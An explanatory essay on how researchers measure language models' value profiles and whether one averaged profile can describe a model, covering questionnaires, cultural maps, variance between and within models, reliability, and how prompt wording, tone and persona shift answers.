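# Whether one average value profile can describe a language model

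## What a value profile is and how it is averaged

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. People ask these products about family quarrels, career decisions and religious doubts, and the replies lean towards certain values, such as keeping the peace or striking out on one's own. Researchers measure these leanings mostly with tools that psychologists built for people. The result is usually a value profile, a list of scores for how much weight a model's answers or choices give to each of several values.

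Most published value profiles are averages. A research team asks one model many questions, often in several wordings and sometimes with the model playing several characters, and averages the answers into one number per value. The resulting aggregate profile is compact and easy to compare, but the answers behind it can differ widely depending on the character the model plays, the task it is doing and the language it is using. Whether one average can still describe the model depends on how large those differences are and what the average is used for.

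The table below shows one such profile. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models between February and April 2025, including the November 2024 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The psychologist Schwartz (2021) defines the ten values in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*.

| Value | What it covers | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one deals with often | +0.53 |
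| Self-Direction | Independent thought and action | +0.33 |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | +0.30 |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | +0.26 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | +0.13 |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | 0.00 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | −0.10 |
| Power | Control over people and resources | −0.22 |
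| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | −0.24 |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | −0.53 |

The model rates replies on a six-point scale, and a score of zero means its average rating across the whole test. GPT-4o rated replies linked to Benevolence about half a point above its average and replies linked to Tradition about half a point below.

### How a chat model comes to answer a value question

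Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of books, articles, websites and forum threads. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing on models, describes the network as learning P(x_t | x_<t), the probability of each possible next token given all the text before it. This task doesn't favour any one author's values, because the text comes from many people who disagree, and a good predictor has to continue each person's writing as that person would.

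*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with a short story. Linda wants a job reference from her former colleague David, who secretly wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a network has to model what each of them wants. The paper uses the word persona for any character that a model can simulate in this way, whether a real person, a fictional one or an AI.

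In the next stage, post-training, developers feed the network dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. This produces the Assistant persona, the character that users talk to unless someone asks for a different one. Marks and colleagues think post-training mainly refines one of the many characters the network can already simulate, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

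A prompt, which is the input someone gives the model, can still bring out the other characters. It can assign a persona ("You are a retired judge") or a task ("write a news article about this strike"). Either one changes the probabilities of the next tokens without changing the model's parameters. The model therefore always answers a value question as some persona and in some context, where context means everything in the input apart from the question. The answer also depends on chance, since most chat products draw each token at random from the predicted probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness they allow, and researchers often turn it down to zero.

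### Questionnaires, choices and labels

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as Benevolence and Universalism, are easy to pursue together, while opposite values, such as Benevolence and Power, conflict. Researchers most often measure values with questionnaires. The 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) measures the ten values through short descriptions of people. One description, for Hedonism, is "It is important to her to have a good time", and respondents choose one of six answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

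The portraits mention no workplace, family or other setting. Schwartz leaves context out on purpose because, in the theory, basic values are goals that people carry from one situation to the next. He says that priorities in particular situations may vary around the general ones, and that researchers can measure them by changing the instructions. A person who fills in the form can look back over years of varied situations, but a model has only the prompt. Even when no setting is mentioned, the model is therefore answering in one rather unusual context, a chat that contains a questionnaire.

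The World Values Survey has measured social, political and religious attitudes in many countries, in waves, since the 1980s. For one item, respondents say whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. In the 2018 Iraqi sample, 132 of 1,200 respondents chose trust and 1,042 chose caution (IHSN catalogue entry, *World Values Survey*, 2023). Ten such indicators, including happiness, national pride and views on abortion, determine each country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression (*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, 2026).

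Researchers also place models on the same map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten questions to 12 models and averaged each model's position over ten wordings of the instructions. GPT-4o scored 3.66 on the self-expression axis and 0.18 on the secular axis. Every model they could place was in the self-expressive half of the map. A country's point averages the answers of many people (1,200 for Iraq), while a model's point averages a single network's results across the ten wordings.

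Forced choice dispenses with rating scales. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", with only "A" or "B" as permitted answers. Each pair appeared in both orders, and repeated answers gave a probability that outcome x beats outcome y. The researchers then gave every outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², and searched for the means and variances that best reproduce the choices under this rule:

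P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If two means are one unit apart and the variances add up to one, the formula predicts that the model will pick the outcome with the higher mean about 84% of the time. The mean μ is the outcome's fitted utility. These utilities rank the outcomes, but someone still has to group the outcomes under headings such as Security or Power to produce a value profile. Averaging already affects the results at this stage, because a model that always picks "A", whichever outcome that is, averages 50% for every pair, the same as a model with no preference.

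Another method builds the profile from replies the model wrote for users, rather than from its answers to questions about values. A person or a second model labels each reply in a set of real conversations with the values it expresses, and the profile is the share of replies that carry each label. Suppose a user writes "What can I do, if I feel lonely", a real message from a public collection of chats, and the reply suggests getting back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. Many labellers would probably choose Benevolence. Han and colleagues asked people how similar this reply was to their own thoughts, and those who identified with it tended to score higher on Achievement and Power and lower on Benevolence. The same researchers sampled 20 items from each of two labelled datasets. The labels matched the values of the people who identified with the text for one item in the first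 dataset and two in the second. These results don't prove the labels wrong, because the samples were small and agreeing with a text is different from finding a value expressed in it, but the profile still depends partly on the labeller.

### From single answers to one profile

The GPT-4o profile in the table began with about 1.1 million questions that people had put to chatbots, to the advice column Dear Abby and to a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Han and colleagues kept 104 of them. They had a smaller OpenAI model discard factual questions and pick out those likely to engage many values, then made the final selection by hand. GPT-4o wrote five differing replies to each question, which made 520 pairs. (The GPT-4o releases in the test thus rated text from their own model family.)

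To link the replies to values, the researchers then recruited 681 people, who rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. A reply counts towards a value if its ratings correlate with people's scores on that value at 0.3 or more. For example, one question comes from someone who shops out of boredom, and a reply that recommends urban exploration or geocaching instead counts towards Hedonism, with a correlation of 0.345. That correlation is modest, so a value score needs many such items before it means much.

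The models then saw each pair with the question "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?" and had to answer with one of six fixed phrases. Each model rated the whole set at temperature zero under six prompts, which combined three wordings with two orders of the answer options. For the main results, the researchers assigned no persona, so the models answered as the Assistant persona. The researchers converted the phrases to numbers and averaged them over the six prompts, then over the items for each value. Finally, they subtracted the model's mean rating across all items, a step psychologists call centring.

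The choice of items alone can change the order of values in a profile. *STONIC* (2026), a framework for comparing methods of value profiling, found different top values across four collections of scenarios. Security led in two of them, Conformity and Benevolence led in a collection of everyday dilemmas, and Benevolence and Achievement led in the scenarios that Han and colleagues had assembled. But Achievement is near the bottom of most profiles that Han and colleagues published from those same scenarios. The two projects tested different models and scored them differently, so this contrast has more than one possible cause.

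Prompts matter partly because they determine who the model answers as. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) uses one wording that asks the model to respond as if it were an individual reflecting on its current internal state, and another that asks a different question, which values are typical of its responses and behaviour in general. Nguyen and Ahmad told every model that it was a human, so their map shows how models answer as an unspecified human and may not show how the Assistant persona would answer. In a side experiment, Han and colleagues had GPT-4o answer first as a man and then as a woman. The male persona scored 0.58 higher on Tradition, while the three dated GPT-4o releases in their main test differ by at most 0.18.

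Centring corrects for respondents who tick high numbers for everything. It also fits Schwartz's argument that behaviour follows from trade-offs between values, so their relative importance is what counts. But centring removes the overall level of the ratings. Suppose one model averages 5.0 on Benevolence items and 4.5 on the whole test, and another averages 2.5 and 2.0. Both receive +0.5 for Benevolence, although the first endorsed nearly everything and the second rejected nearly everything. Borg and Bardi (2016) argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that a person's mean rating can reflect how strongly values guide that person's life, and is not always just a habit of ticking high or low. Centring also makes the scores depend on each other, so a value can drop in the profile because ratings for other values went up.

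The average also removes the spread between answers, which is the larger loss when describing a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ten scores in the same test all lie between −0.03 and +0.07. A model could produce such a flat profile by rating every reply nearly the same, or by reacting strongly in both directions so that its ratings cancel within each value. Refusals can disappear as well. Llama 3.1 8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion in every wording that Nguyen and Ahmad tried, so it has no position on their map, even though a consistent refusal is fairly informative.

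Researchers do not have to publish just one profile per model. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), for example, converts World Values Survey answers into a separate ten-value list for each combination of model and context.

### Three claims an average can make

People read a score such as GPT-4o's +0.53 for Benevolence in at least three ways. They may take it as a comparison between models, meaning that GPT-4o gives Benevolence more relative weight than Claude 3 Haiku, which scored +0.06. They may take it as a prediction of how GPT-4o will respond in a given conversation, for example when a manager asks how to handle a layoff. Or they may take it as a description of a value that GPT-4o has. These claims need different evidence, and a result that supports one can fail to support another or even count against it.

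Comparing models requires that they keep their order when the test changes. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) checked this for twenty models, using scenarios that offer two defensible courses of action. The order of the models held across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, while their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. The stable order is useful for ranking models, but the shifting scores make it hard to predict what one model will do in a particular setting. For example, if a change of topic moves every model's score by the same amount in the same direction, the ranking stays the same but the forecast for each model is wrong.

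Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested prediction more directly. For each of eight open models, they compared the PVQ-40 profile with one built from the probabilities the model assigns to value-linked replies to everyday queries. The rank correlation between the two profiles averaged 0.31 and ranged from −0.08 to 0.72 across models, while two versions of the questionnaire had a correlation of 0.74. Among people, questionnaire scores helped predict which replies a person would identify with, so the replies are related to the questionnaire. Some doubt remains because the method scores ready-made replies rather than text the models write freely, but on this evidence a questionnaire average is a weak guide to conversation for most of the models tested.

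The claim that a model has the values in its profile goes further than using the profile for comparison or prediction, and researchers disagree about what would support it. Mazeika and colleagues found that large models rarely choose in circles (x over y, y over z, z over x) and conclude that value systems have emerged in a meaningful sense. Ye and colleagues use psychological terms only for regular patterns in a model's responses and make no claim about an inner state. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to talk about the Assistant's values, as one would talk about the values of a character in a novel, but consider it risky to say that the network itself has values. On their view, the +0.53 describes the Assistant persona, even if it predicted all of the Assistant's replies, and the same network could get a quite different score while playing another character.

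## When an average describes the things averaged

GPT-4o's +0.53 for Benevolence summarises many ratings. How informative it is depends on how far those ratings lie from GPT-4o's average and how far that average lies from other models' averages. Statisticians compare these distances by splitting up the variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean.

### Variance between models and within them

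Suppose a research team scores several models on one value in the same set of contexts. The variance of all the scores together is the sum of two parts:

total variance = B + W

B, the between-model variance, is the variance of the models' averages around the overall mean. W, the within-model variance, is the variance of each model's scores around that model's own average, averaged over the models. The between-model share is B / (B + W), which psychologists call the intraclass correlation. It is 0 when all models have the same average and 1 when each model scores the same in every context.

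The table below scores two invented models, Alder and Birch, for caution on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Model | Coding | Fiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Birch | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The overall mean is 5. Each model's average is 1 point away from it, so B = 1² = 1. Each score is 2 points away from its model's average, so W = 2² = 4. The between-model share of the variance is therefore 1/5, or 20%. The other 80% lies within the models, yet Alder is 2 points more cautious than Birch in both tasks. Moving from coding to fiction lowers both models' scores by 4 points, which creates the variance within each model but leaves the gap between them unchanged.

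Now suppose the two models react differently to the change of task.

| Model | Coding | Fiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Birch | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Alder's score drops 7 points and Birch's doesn't change. This is an interaction, meaning that the context shifts one model's values differently from another's. The between-model share falls to 1% (B is 0.0625 and W is 6.125), and which model is more cautious depends on the task.

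Researchers can't tell from a low share alone which of these situations they are in, because W combines shifts shared by all models, interactions, and chance variation such as the random choice of tokens. Shared shifts don't change the ranking of models, but interactions can. Researchers therefore need to measure stability as well as the share.

Two such measures are easy to confuse because both concern whether an order survives a change of context. Rank-order stability concerns the order of the models on one value, while ipsative stability concerns the order of the values within one model. In the next invented table, each model divides 8 points between two values.

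| Model | Value | Coding | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Security | 6 | 3 |
| Alder | Stimulation | 2 | 5 |
| Birch | Security | 5 | 2 |
| Birch | Stimulation | 3 | 6 |

Alder scores higher than Birch on Security in both tasks, and Birch scores higher on Stimulation in both, so rank-order stability is perfect. But both models score highest on Security in coding and on Stimulation in fiction, so there is no ipsative stability. Ipsative stability can also occur without rank-order stability, as it would if both models scored highest on Security in both tasks but a different model scored higher on it in each.

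With more models and values, researchers usually express rank-order and ipsative stability as correlations. For rank-order stability, they correlate the models' scores on a value in one context with the same models' scores in another. For ipsative stability, they correlate one model's scores on all the values in one context with its scores in another. Didenko and colleagues reported a stable order among twenty models, which is evidence of rank-order stability. Song and colleagues used an ipsative measure, comparing the order of values within each model, and found a weak correlation between questionnaire and conversation profiles. The two results are compatible, since a set of models can keep its ranking while each model's priorities change.

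### Why a weak description can be a reliable comparison

Suppose the between-model share is 3%, so that B is 3 and W is 97 when the total variance is 100. We can learn almost nothing about how a model compares with others from one score in one context, but we can learn a good deal from the average of many scores.

Let a team draw n contexts at random, independently for each model, and average the scores. Each average will miss the model's true mean by some amount, and the variance of that error is W/n, because independent errors partly cancel. The averages the team observes therefore vary between models with a variance of B + W/n, of which only B comes from real differences. The reliability of the averages is the real part divided by the whole:

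reliability = B / (B + W/n)

It is also the correlation to expect if a second team repeated the study on the same models with n fresh contexts each. For a share of 3%, it rises like this:

| Contexts per model | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 300 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 |

With 300 contexts, the averages rank models about as reliably as a good psychological test ranks people, but they barely help predict the score of a single reply. With a total variance of 100, scores have a standard deviation of 10. Knowing which model wrote a reply, and that model's exact mean, reduces the variance to 97 and the standard deviation to 9.85. This cuts the typical error by 1.5%, and adding more contexts can't reduce it further, because W measures real differences between replies.

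Two features of real tests change these numbers. First, teams usually give every model the same questions. Shifts that all models share then cancel out of the comparison, leaving only interactions and chance variation in W. In the first Alder and Birch table, a single context was enough to rank the two models correctly, although the share was only 20%. The formula therefore underestimates how accurately such tests rank models.

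The other feature, which works in the opposite direction and does more harm, is that the contexts in a test are rarely independent draws from everything a model does. Han and colleagues' items, for example, all had the model rate a ready-made reply. Suppose that 27 of the 97 points of within-model variance come from models reacting differently to different kinds of task, and that all 300 contexts belong to one kind. Adding more contexts of that kind doesn't reduce those 27 points. As a measure of the models' means over all tasks, the average now has a reliability of 3 / (3 + 27 + 70/300), or about 0.10. A second test with 300 new questions of the same kind would still agree with it almost perfectly, at 0.99, so a team that checks its test only against a similar one wouldn't detect the low reliability across tasks.

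### How the mix changes the average

Every average over contexts depends on a choice about how much weight to give each context. In the second Alder and Birch table, Alder scored 8 for caution in coding and 1 in fiction, while Birch scored 5 in both. A test with equal numbers of coding and fiction prompts gives Alder 4.5 and Birch 5, so Birch looks more cautious. A test of the same models with 80% coding prompts gives Alder 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6 and Birch 5, so Alder looks more cautious, though neither test contains an error. The two models tie when coding makes up four sevenths of the test, or about 57%, and Alder scores higher when the share of coding is larger than that.

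The between-model share also depends on the mix. For the same two models, it is 1% with equal numbers of prompts and 14% with the 80/20 mix. Published shares are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar contexts in similar proportions.

Only an interaction can reverse the order in this way. In the first table, where both models dropped by 4 points, Alder stays 2 points ahead under any mix. The proportions therefore matter little for ranking models when a researcher finds little interaction. If there is a lot, the researcher has to justify the proportions by what the average is for. A firm that uses a model to write code has good reason to weight coding heavily. Someone worried about rare but harmful replies may care about a context that makes up a thousandth of all use, which would barely affect an average weighted by frequency.

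Even a well-chosen mix of prompts can produce an average that fits none of them. A model might score 9 for caution on half its prompts, perhaps those that mention medicine or weapons, and 1 on the other half. Its mean would be 5, but anyone who expected moderate caution would be wrong on every prompt. A model that scores 5 on every prompt has the same mean. The standard deviation (4 for the first model, 0 for the second) would show that the first model's scores vary, but a plot would also show that they form two peaks, which would be a reason to look for what separates the two groups of prompts.

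### People who differ from themselves

Personality psychologists spent decades on the same problem. A trait such as extraversion is a kind of average, since it describes how someone generally acts. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed studies that measured the same people in different situations. Fleeson recounts in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that the correlations between behaviour in one situation and another were no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. The most talkative people at a party were unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. Some psychologists concluded from this low rank-order stability that traits did not exist.

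Fleeson studied the question by recording behaviour as it happened. In this kind of study, participants carry a handheld device for a few weeks. Several times a day they rate, from 1 to 7, how well each of five traits describes what they are doing at that moment. This gives each person a distribution of scores for each trait, such as extraversion. The typical person's scores varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages varied from each other, and as much as the same person's moods did. In later work with Gallagher, described in *How Stable, Really?*, Fleeson found that a typical person regularly shows most levels of most traits.

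The averages, by contrast, correlated at around 0.9 when Fleeson compared each person's mean in one week with the same person's mean in another. The reliability formula accounts for this fairly well. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites between-person shares of 0.18 to 0.33 for momentary behaviour on the same five traits. If people report five times a day for a week, n is 35, and the formula predicts correlations between 0.88 and 0.95.

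Fleeson concludes that both sides of the debate were right. Traits are poor at predicting what someone will do at a given moment but very good at predicting how that person will act on average over weeks. Similarly, differences between models can be real even when the between-model share is low, and a model's average may not predict a given reply even when the ranking of models is reliable. The argument depends on the weeks being alike. Someone who changed jobs between the two measurements and spent the second week in seminars might have produced a different average with the same dispositions.

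Mischel, working with Yuichi Shoda and others, instead looked for order in the variation itself. They recorded how each child at a summer camp behaved in particular situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. Some children became aggressive mainly with other children and some mainly with adults, and these patterns tended to recur. Mischel and Shoda described them as if–then patterns, in which a child responds to a particular situation with a particular behaviour. Two children can have the same average level of aggression but opposite patterns, so the average doesn't show what is most characteristic of each.

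In statistical terms, an if–then pattern is an interaction that repeats. For example, Alder's caution is 8 if the task is coding and 1 if it is fiction. Those two numbers describe the model completely within this small example, while the average of 4.5 describes neither task. But a researcher who wants separate numbers has to choose which contexts to separate and needs enough data for each. *Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) combines this approach with averages. It describes a trait as a distribution of momentary states and adds the mechanisms by which a person reacts to situations, so the theory has to explain the spread of those states as well as their centre.

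Values look steadier than momentary behaviour, at least on questionnaires. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports on 10,860 people who filled in value questionnaires repeatedly over 11 years. Differences between people accounted for 45% (Hedonism) to 59% (Conformity) of the variance, after the same kind of centring that Han and colleagues applied to models. Part of the contrast with the 18 to 33% for behaviour probably comes from the method. People answer questionnaires about their lives in general, whereas those using the handheld devices answered while at work, at dinner or in traffic. For a fair comparison, a model's answers to repeated questionnaires should be compared with the Dutch figures, and its replies to users with varied requests should be compared with Fleeson's.

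### Nations whose citizens disagree

Cross-cultural psychologists average over people instead of occasions. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) asked how much values differ between countries and how much people within a country agree. They used three sets of data, each with a different questionnaire: 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries, 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people from representative samples in 62 countries. People across the world agreed on value priorities more than they disagreed, and only conformity values looked like good candidates for values that people share within a culture but not across cultures. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that Fischer and Schwartz found that country explains on average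 only 2 to 12% of the variance between individuals.

National averages can still be reliable because they combine many people's answers. If 2% of the variance lies between countries and a country has 1,200 respondents, about the size of the Iraqi sample in the World Values Survey, the reliability of its mean is 0.96. This assumes random sampling and a questionnaire that works equally well everywhere. A country's position on a cultural map can therefore be fairly exact even if it is a poor guide to an individual citizen's values.

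The between-country share also varies widely by topic. Palikot, Haas and Kryś, in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025), calculated it for 243 World Values Survey questions, with respondents from 59 countries. Country accounted for an average of 31% of the variance on questions about sexuality and 26% on religion, but 9% on science and technology. A single figure for "how much culture matters" would average over these differences. Teams studying models should likewise report the between-model share for each value separately.

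Groups with similar average scores for a value can also act on it differently. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, to describe situations in which particular values mattered, and the behaviours they named differed between the countries in several meaningful ways. The researchers also cite earlier work on Turkey, where people value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. A questionnaire with only abstract questions about equality would not detect this difference. Two models with equal scores for Universalism could likewise differ, one showing the value in how it discusses refugees and the other in how it discusses forests.

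In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) object to national averages altogether. Psychologists check that the items of a questionnaire agree with one another before averaging them, but they seldom check whether the people in a country agree before averaging their answers. Witte and colleagues argue that the resulting average describes a fictitious middle individual.

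Their tables list ten ideal types derived from Schwartz's circle of values, each a ranking of all ten values. Someone of the Conformity type ranks Conformity first and puts Hedonism and Stimulation joint last. Someone of the Stimulation type ranks Stimulation first and puts Conformity, Tradition and Security joint last. In a country divided equally between these two types, the average rank of every value would lie between 5 and 6.25 on a scale from 1 to 10. The country would appear to have no priorities, although every citizen had strong ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's flat profile may result from the same kind of cancelling.

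Witte and colleagues propose counting types instead. They correlate each person's ranking with ten ideal rankings, assign the person to a type if a correlation reaches 0.50, and place everyone else in an unclassified group. A country's profile is then the frequency of each type. This method keeps the two camps visible but discards how strongly people hold their preferences. A team could apply it to a model by classifying the profile from each context or persona, although a single reply would rarely contain enough information to rank ten values.

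Averages over groups can also lead to what social scientists call the ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. The mistake can concern how values relate to each other as well as how high they are. Suppose the model Alder scores 2 for caution and 6 for warmth in one chat, then 4 and 4 in another. A second model, Birch, scores 4 and 8 in one chat, then 6 and 6 in another. The averages are 3 and 5 for Alder and 5 and 7 for Birch, so the more cautious model is also the warmer one, even though each model is less warm in its more cautious chat. A developer who relied on the averages and instructed either model to be more cautious, hoping to make it warmer, might well make it less warm.

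### Where the comparison with people and nations fails

Fleeson used handheld devices to sample his participants' daily lives. The proportion of parties to seminars in someone's week is a fact about that person, partly a result of their own choices. A country likewise has a population from which a survey can draw. A model has no such fixed population of situations. The same network may write code for one company and comfort lonely users for another, and the proportions change whenever someone builds a new product on it or an old one loses users. The requirement of "independently sampled contexts" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the population to sample. A team can meet it by sampling one service's logs over one month, but the result is an average for that service and month. If the team writes its own list of prompts, it estimates the mean over that list.

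Personas make this worse because anyone can quickly have a model answer as a pirate, a monk or a hedge-fund manager, whereas a researcher can't add citizens with chosen values to a nation. Suppose a set of models has B = 1 and W = 1 when all of them answer as the Assistant persona, for a between-model share of 50%. If a team adds personas that raise W to 9 and leave B unchanged, the share drops to 10%. More extreme personas would lower it further. In Han and colleagues' side experiment, switching persona moved GPT-4o's Tradition score more than three times as far as switching release did. A between-model share therefore means little without a list of the personas used to compute it.

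The set of models is just as arbitrary. Several releases from one developer tend to have similar averages, which keeps B small, while one unusual model can increase it. The people in Fleeson's studies were separate individuals, but models may share training data, and some are slightly altered copies of others.

It is also unclear what the scores mean, and more data can't settle that. Ye and colleagues point out that models' sensitivity to prompts and context strains psychological testing's assumption that traits are stable. They also ask whether a construct such as values means the same thing for a model as for a person. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that a questionnaire validated on people does not remain valid for a model merely because the model can give plausible answers. On one strict view that Lin discusses, a score measures an attribute only if the respondent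 has the attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. A reliability of 0.90 shows that something about the models is repeatable, but it could be either a value or a habit of agreeing with whatever sounds kind.

Chance variation is easier to measure in models than in people. A person who answers the same question twice remembers the first time, and a psychologist can't recreate an earlier situation exactly. But a researcher can start a model afresh and give it exactly the same context a thousand times. Those answers differ only by chance, so the researcher can estimate the chance variation and subtract it from W. The remaining variation depends on the context, though a trivial change of wording can cause it as easily as a change of task.

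## Telling measurement noise from a change in values

Suppose a researcher asks a model twice how important God is in its life, on a scale from 1 to 10, and gets a 7 and then a 4. The difference may come from chance, from slightly different phrasing, or from something relevant in the second prompt, such as an instruction to answer as a sceptical physicist. Of these, only the instruction gives the model a reason to answer differently. Averaging all the answers treats the difference it causes as an error too.

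### What averaging does to each kind of difference

Averaging is appropriate when a model's answers to the same question vary by chance. Nguyen and Ahmad gave Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, the same prompt ten times, asking it to rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.95. The mean of ten such answers has a typical error of 1.95/√10, or about 0.6. With 100 answers, the typical error falls to about 0.2.

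Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that setting the temperature to zero only hides the uncertainty. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable token. If it gives 7 a probability of 51% and 4 a probability of 49%, it will answer 7 every time and appear certain.

Averaging over different wordings works only if researchers sample the wordings fairly. Messing requires the wordings to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that nobody could say in advance which one will produce the higher score. The wordings must also keep the task, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method the same. The error then shrinks as researchers add wordings. But if ten wordings all share a phrase that pushes answers up, their mean is as biased as a single answer. When researchers choose a setting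 deliberately, such as the temperature or the scoring method, Messing recommends either averaging over several settings or showing how much the result depends on the choice.

Repeating the same prompt can't show whether a model's answers depend on the wording. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ-40 to four small models ten times each. Mistral-7B gave the same answer to every item all ten times, while GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every item. Based on repetition alone, Mistral-7B would have been rated the most reliable of the four. But when the researchers paraphrased the prompts, added typing errors or rearranged the options, it kept only about 21% of its original answers.

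Averaging a model's answers is most misleading when the questions describe different situations. Suppose a model tells an employee to follow a manager's instruction about a filing deadline but to refuse an instruction to falsify the accounts. The average is moderate deference, which describes neither piece of advice. The model may well be applying the same values to different facts, so the different answers don't prove that its values changed. But a researcher can only investigate this by analyzing the two cases separately.

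Before averaging the answers to two versions of a question, a researcher can therefore ask whether a person with settled values who understood both versions would have a reason to answer them differently.

### Noise on a cultural survey

Nguyen and Ahmad measured chance and wording separately for the 12 models and ten questions behind their cultural map. They used 30 versions of the instructions: ten descriptions of the respondent, from "an average human being" to "a world citizen", each in a standard, a friendly and a combative tone. They also put each question to each model ten times under one fixed prompt, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random draw. For each model m and question q they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

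NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers across the ten seeds, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 versions. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means one model's answers vary more than the models' averages do.

After refusals, 117 of the 120 model-question pairs remained. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of them (42%) and 2 in 14, with a median of 0.87. The highest ratio was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, on whether abortion is justifiable. Its σ_seed was 4.12 and its σ_prompt was 3.97, while the spread between models was 1.46. Larger models were not reliably steadier. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's did so on two.

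These results mostly concern single answers. If the 30 wordings were a fair sample with independent errors, a ratio of 2 due to wording alone would fall to 2/√30, or about 0.37, for the average of all 30. The 42% is therefore stronger evidence against using one prompt to place a model on a cultural map than against using many.

A low ratio doesn't guarantee steady answers either, because it can come from a large denominator. The models' averages on homosexuality were far apart, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57 even though 25 of the 29 alternative prompts produced a different answer from the reference prompt. Many of those changes were probably small, since the standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

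The formula is also deliberately conservative, because adding the two standard deviations gives the largest combined noise they could produce. If chance and wording act independently, the combined noise is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller. For GPT-4o's answers about happiness, σ_seed is 0.32, σ_prompt is 0.38 and σ_culture is 0.59. The ratio of combined noise to σ_culture is 1.19 with addition, which fails the test, and 0.84 with the square-root formula, which passes.

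The commercial models introduce an error in the other direction. Anthropic doesn't let users set a seed, so Claude's σ_seed is zero on every question by construction, and its ratios are lower bounds. OpenAI does let users set one, but its models answered the 30 versions at their default temperature, so part of GPT-4o's σ_prompt is probably random variation that the formula counts twice. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English, even when testing models built for Chinese and Arabic speakers.

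### Is tone noise?

The friendly prompts invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative ones told it to be direct or decisive. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Each position was already an average over ten descriptions of the respondent, so averaging had not removed the effect. Both tones also tended to push the models towards self-expression and secular values, whereas chance variation wouldn't favour one direction across many models.

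A combative tone gives people no reason to change their minds about abortion, but it may change how they report their views, because the word "decisively" discourages answers near the middle of a scale and a request for honesty encourages admissions. A person with settled views might say 7 to a polite interviewer and 9 to a brusque one. Tone therefore falls between wording and content, and how to treat it depends on the purpose. Researchers comparing models on a map can average over a balanced set of tones, but they need separate results for each tone to learn whether curt users get different moral advice from chatty ones. Nguyen and Ahmad advise researchers to fix the tone in advance and also report results for at least one other tone.

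Some of the ten descriptions of the respondent aren't equivalent either. One survey question is about national pride, and a "world citizen" has a reason to claim less of it than a "typical person". So some of the variation in σ_prompt probably comes from differences in what the prompts mean, not just in how they are worded.

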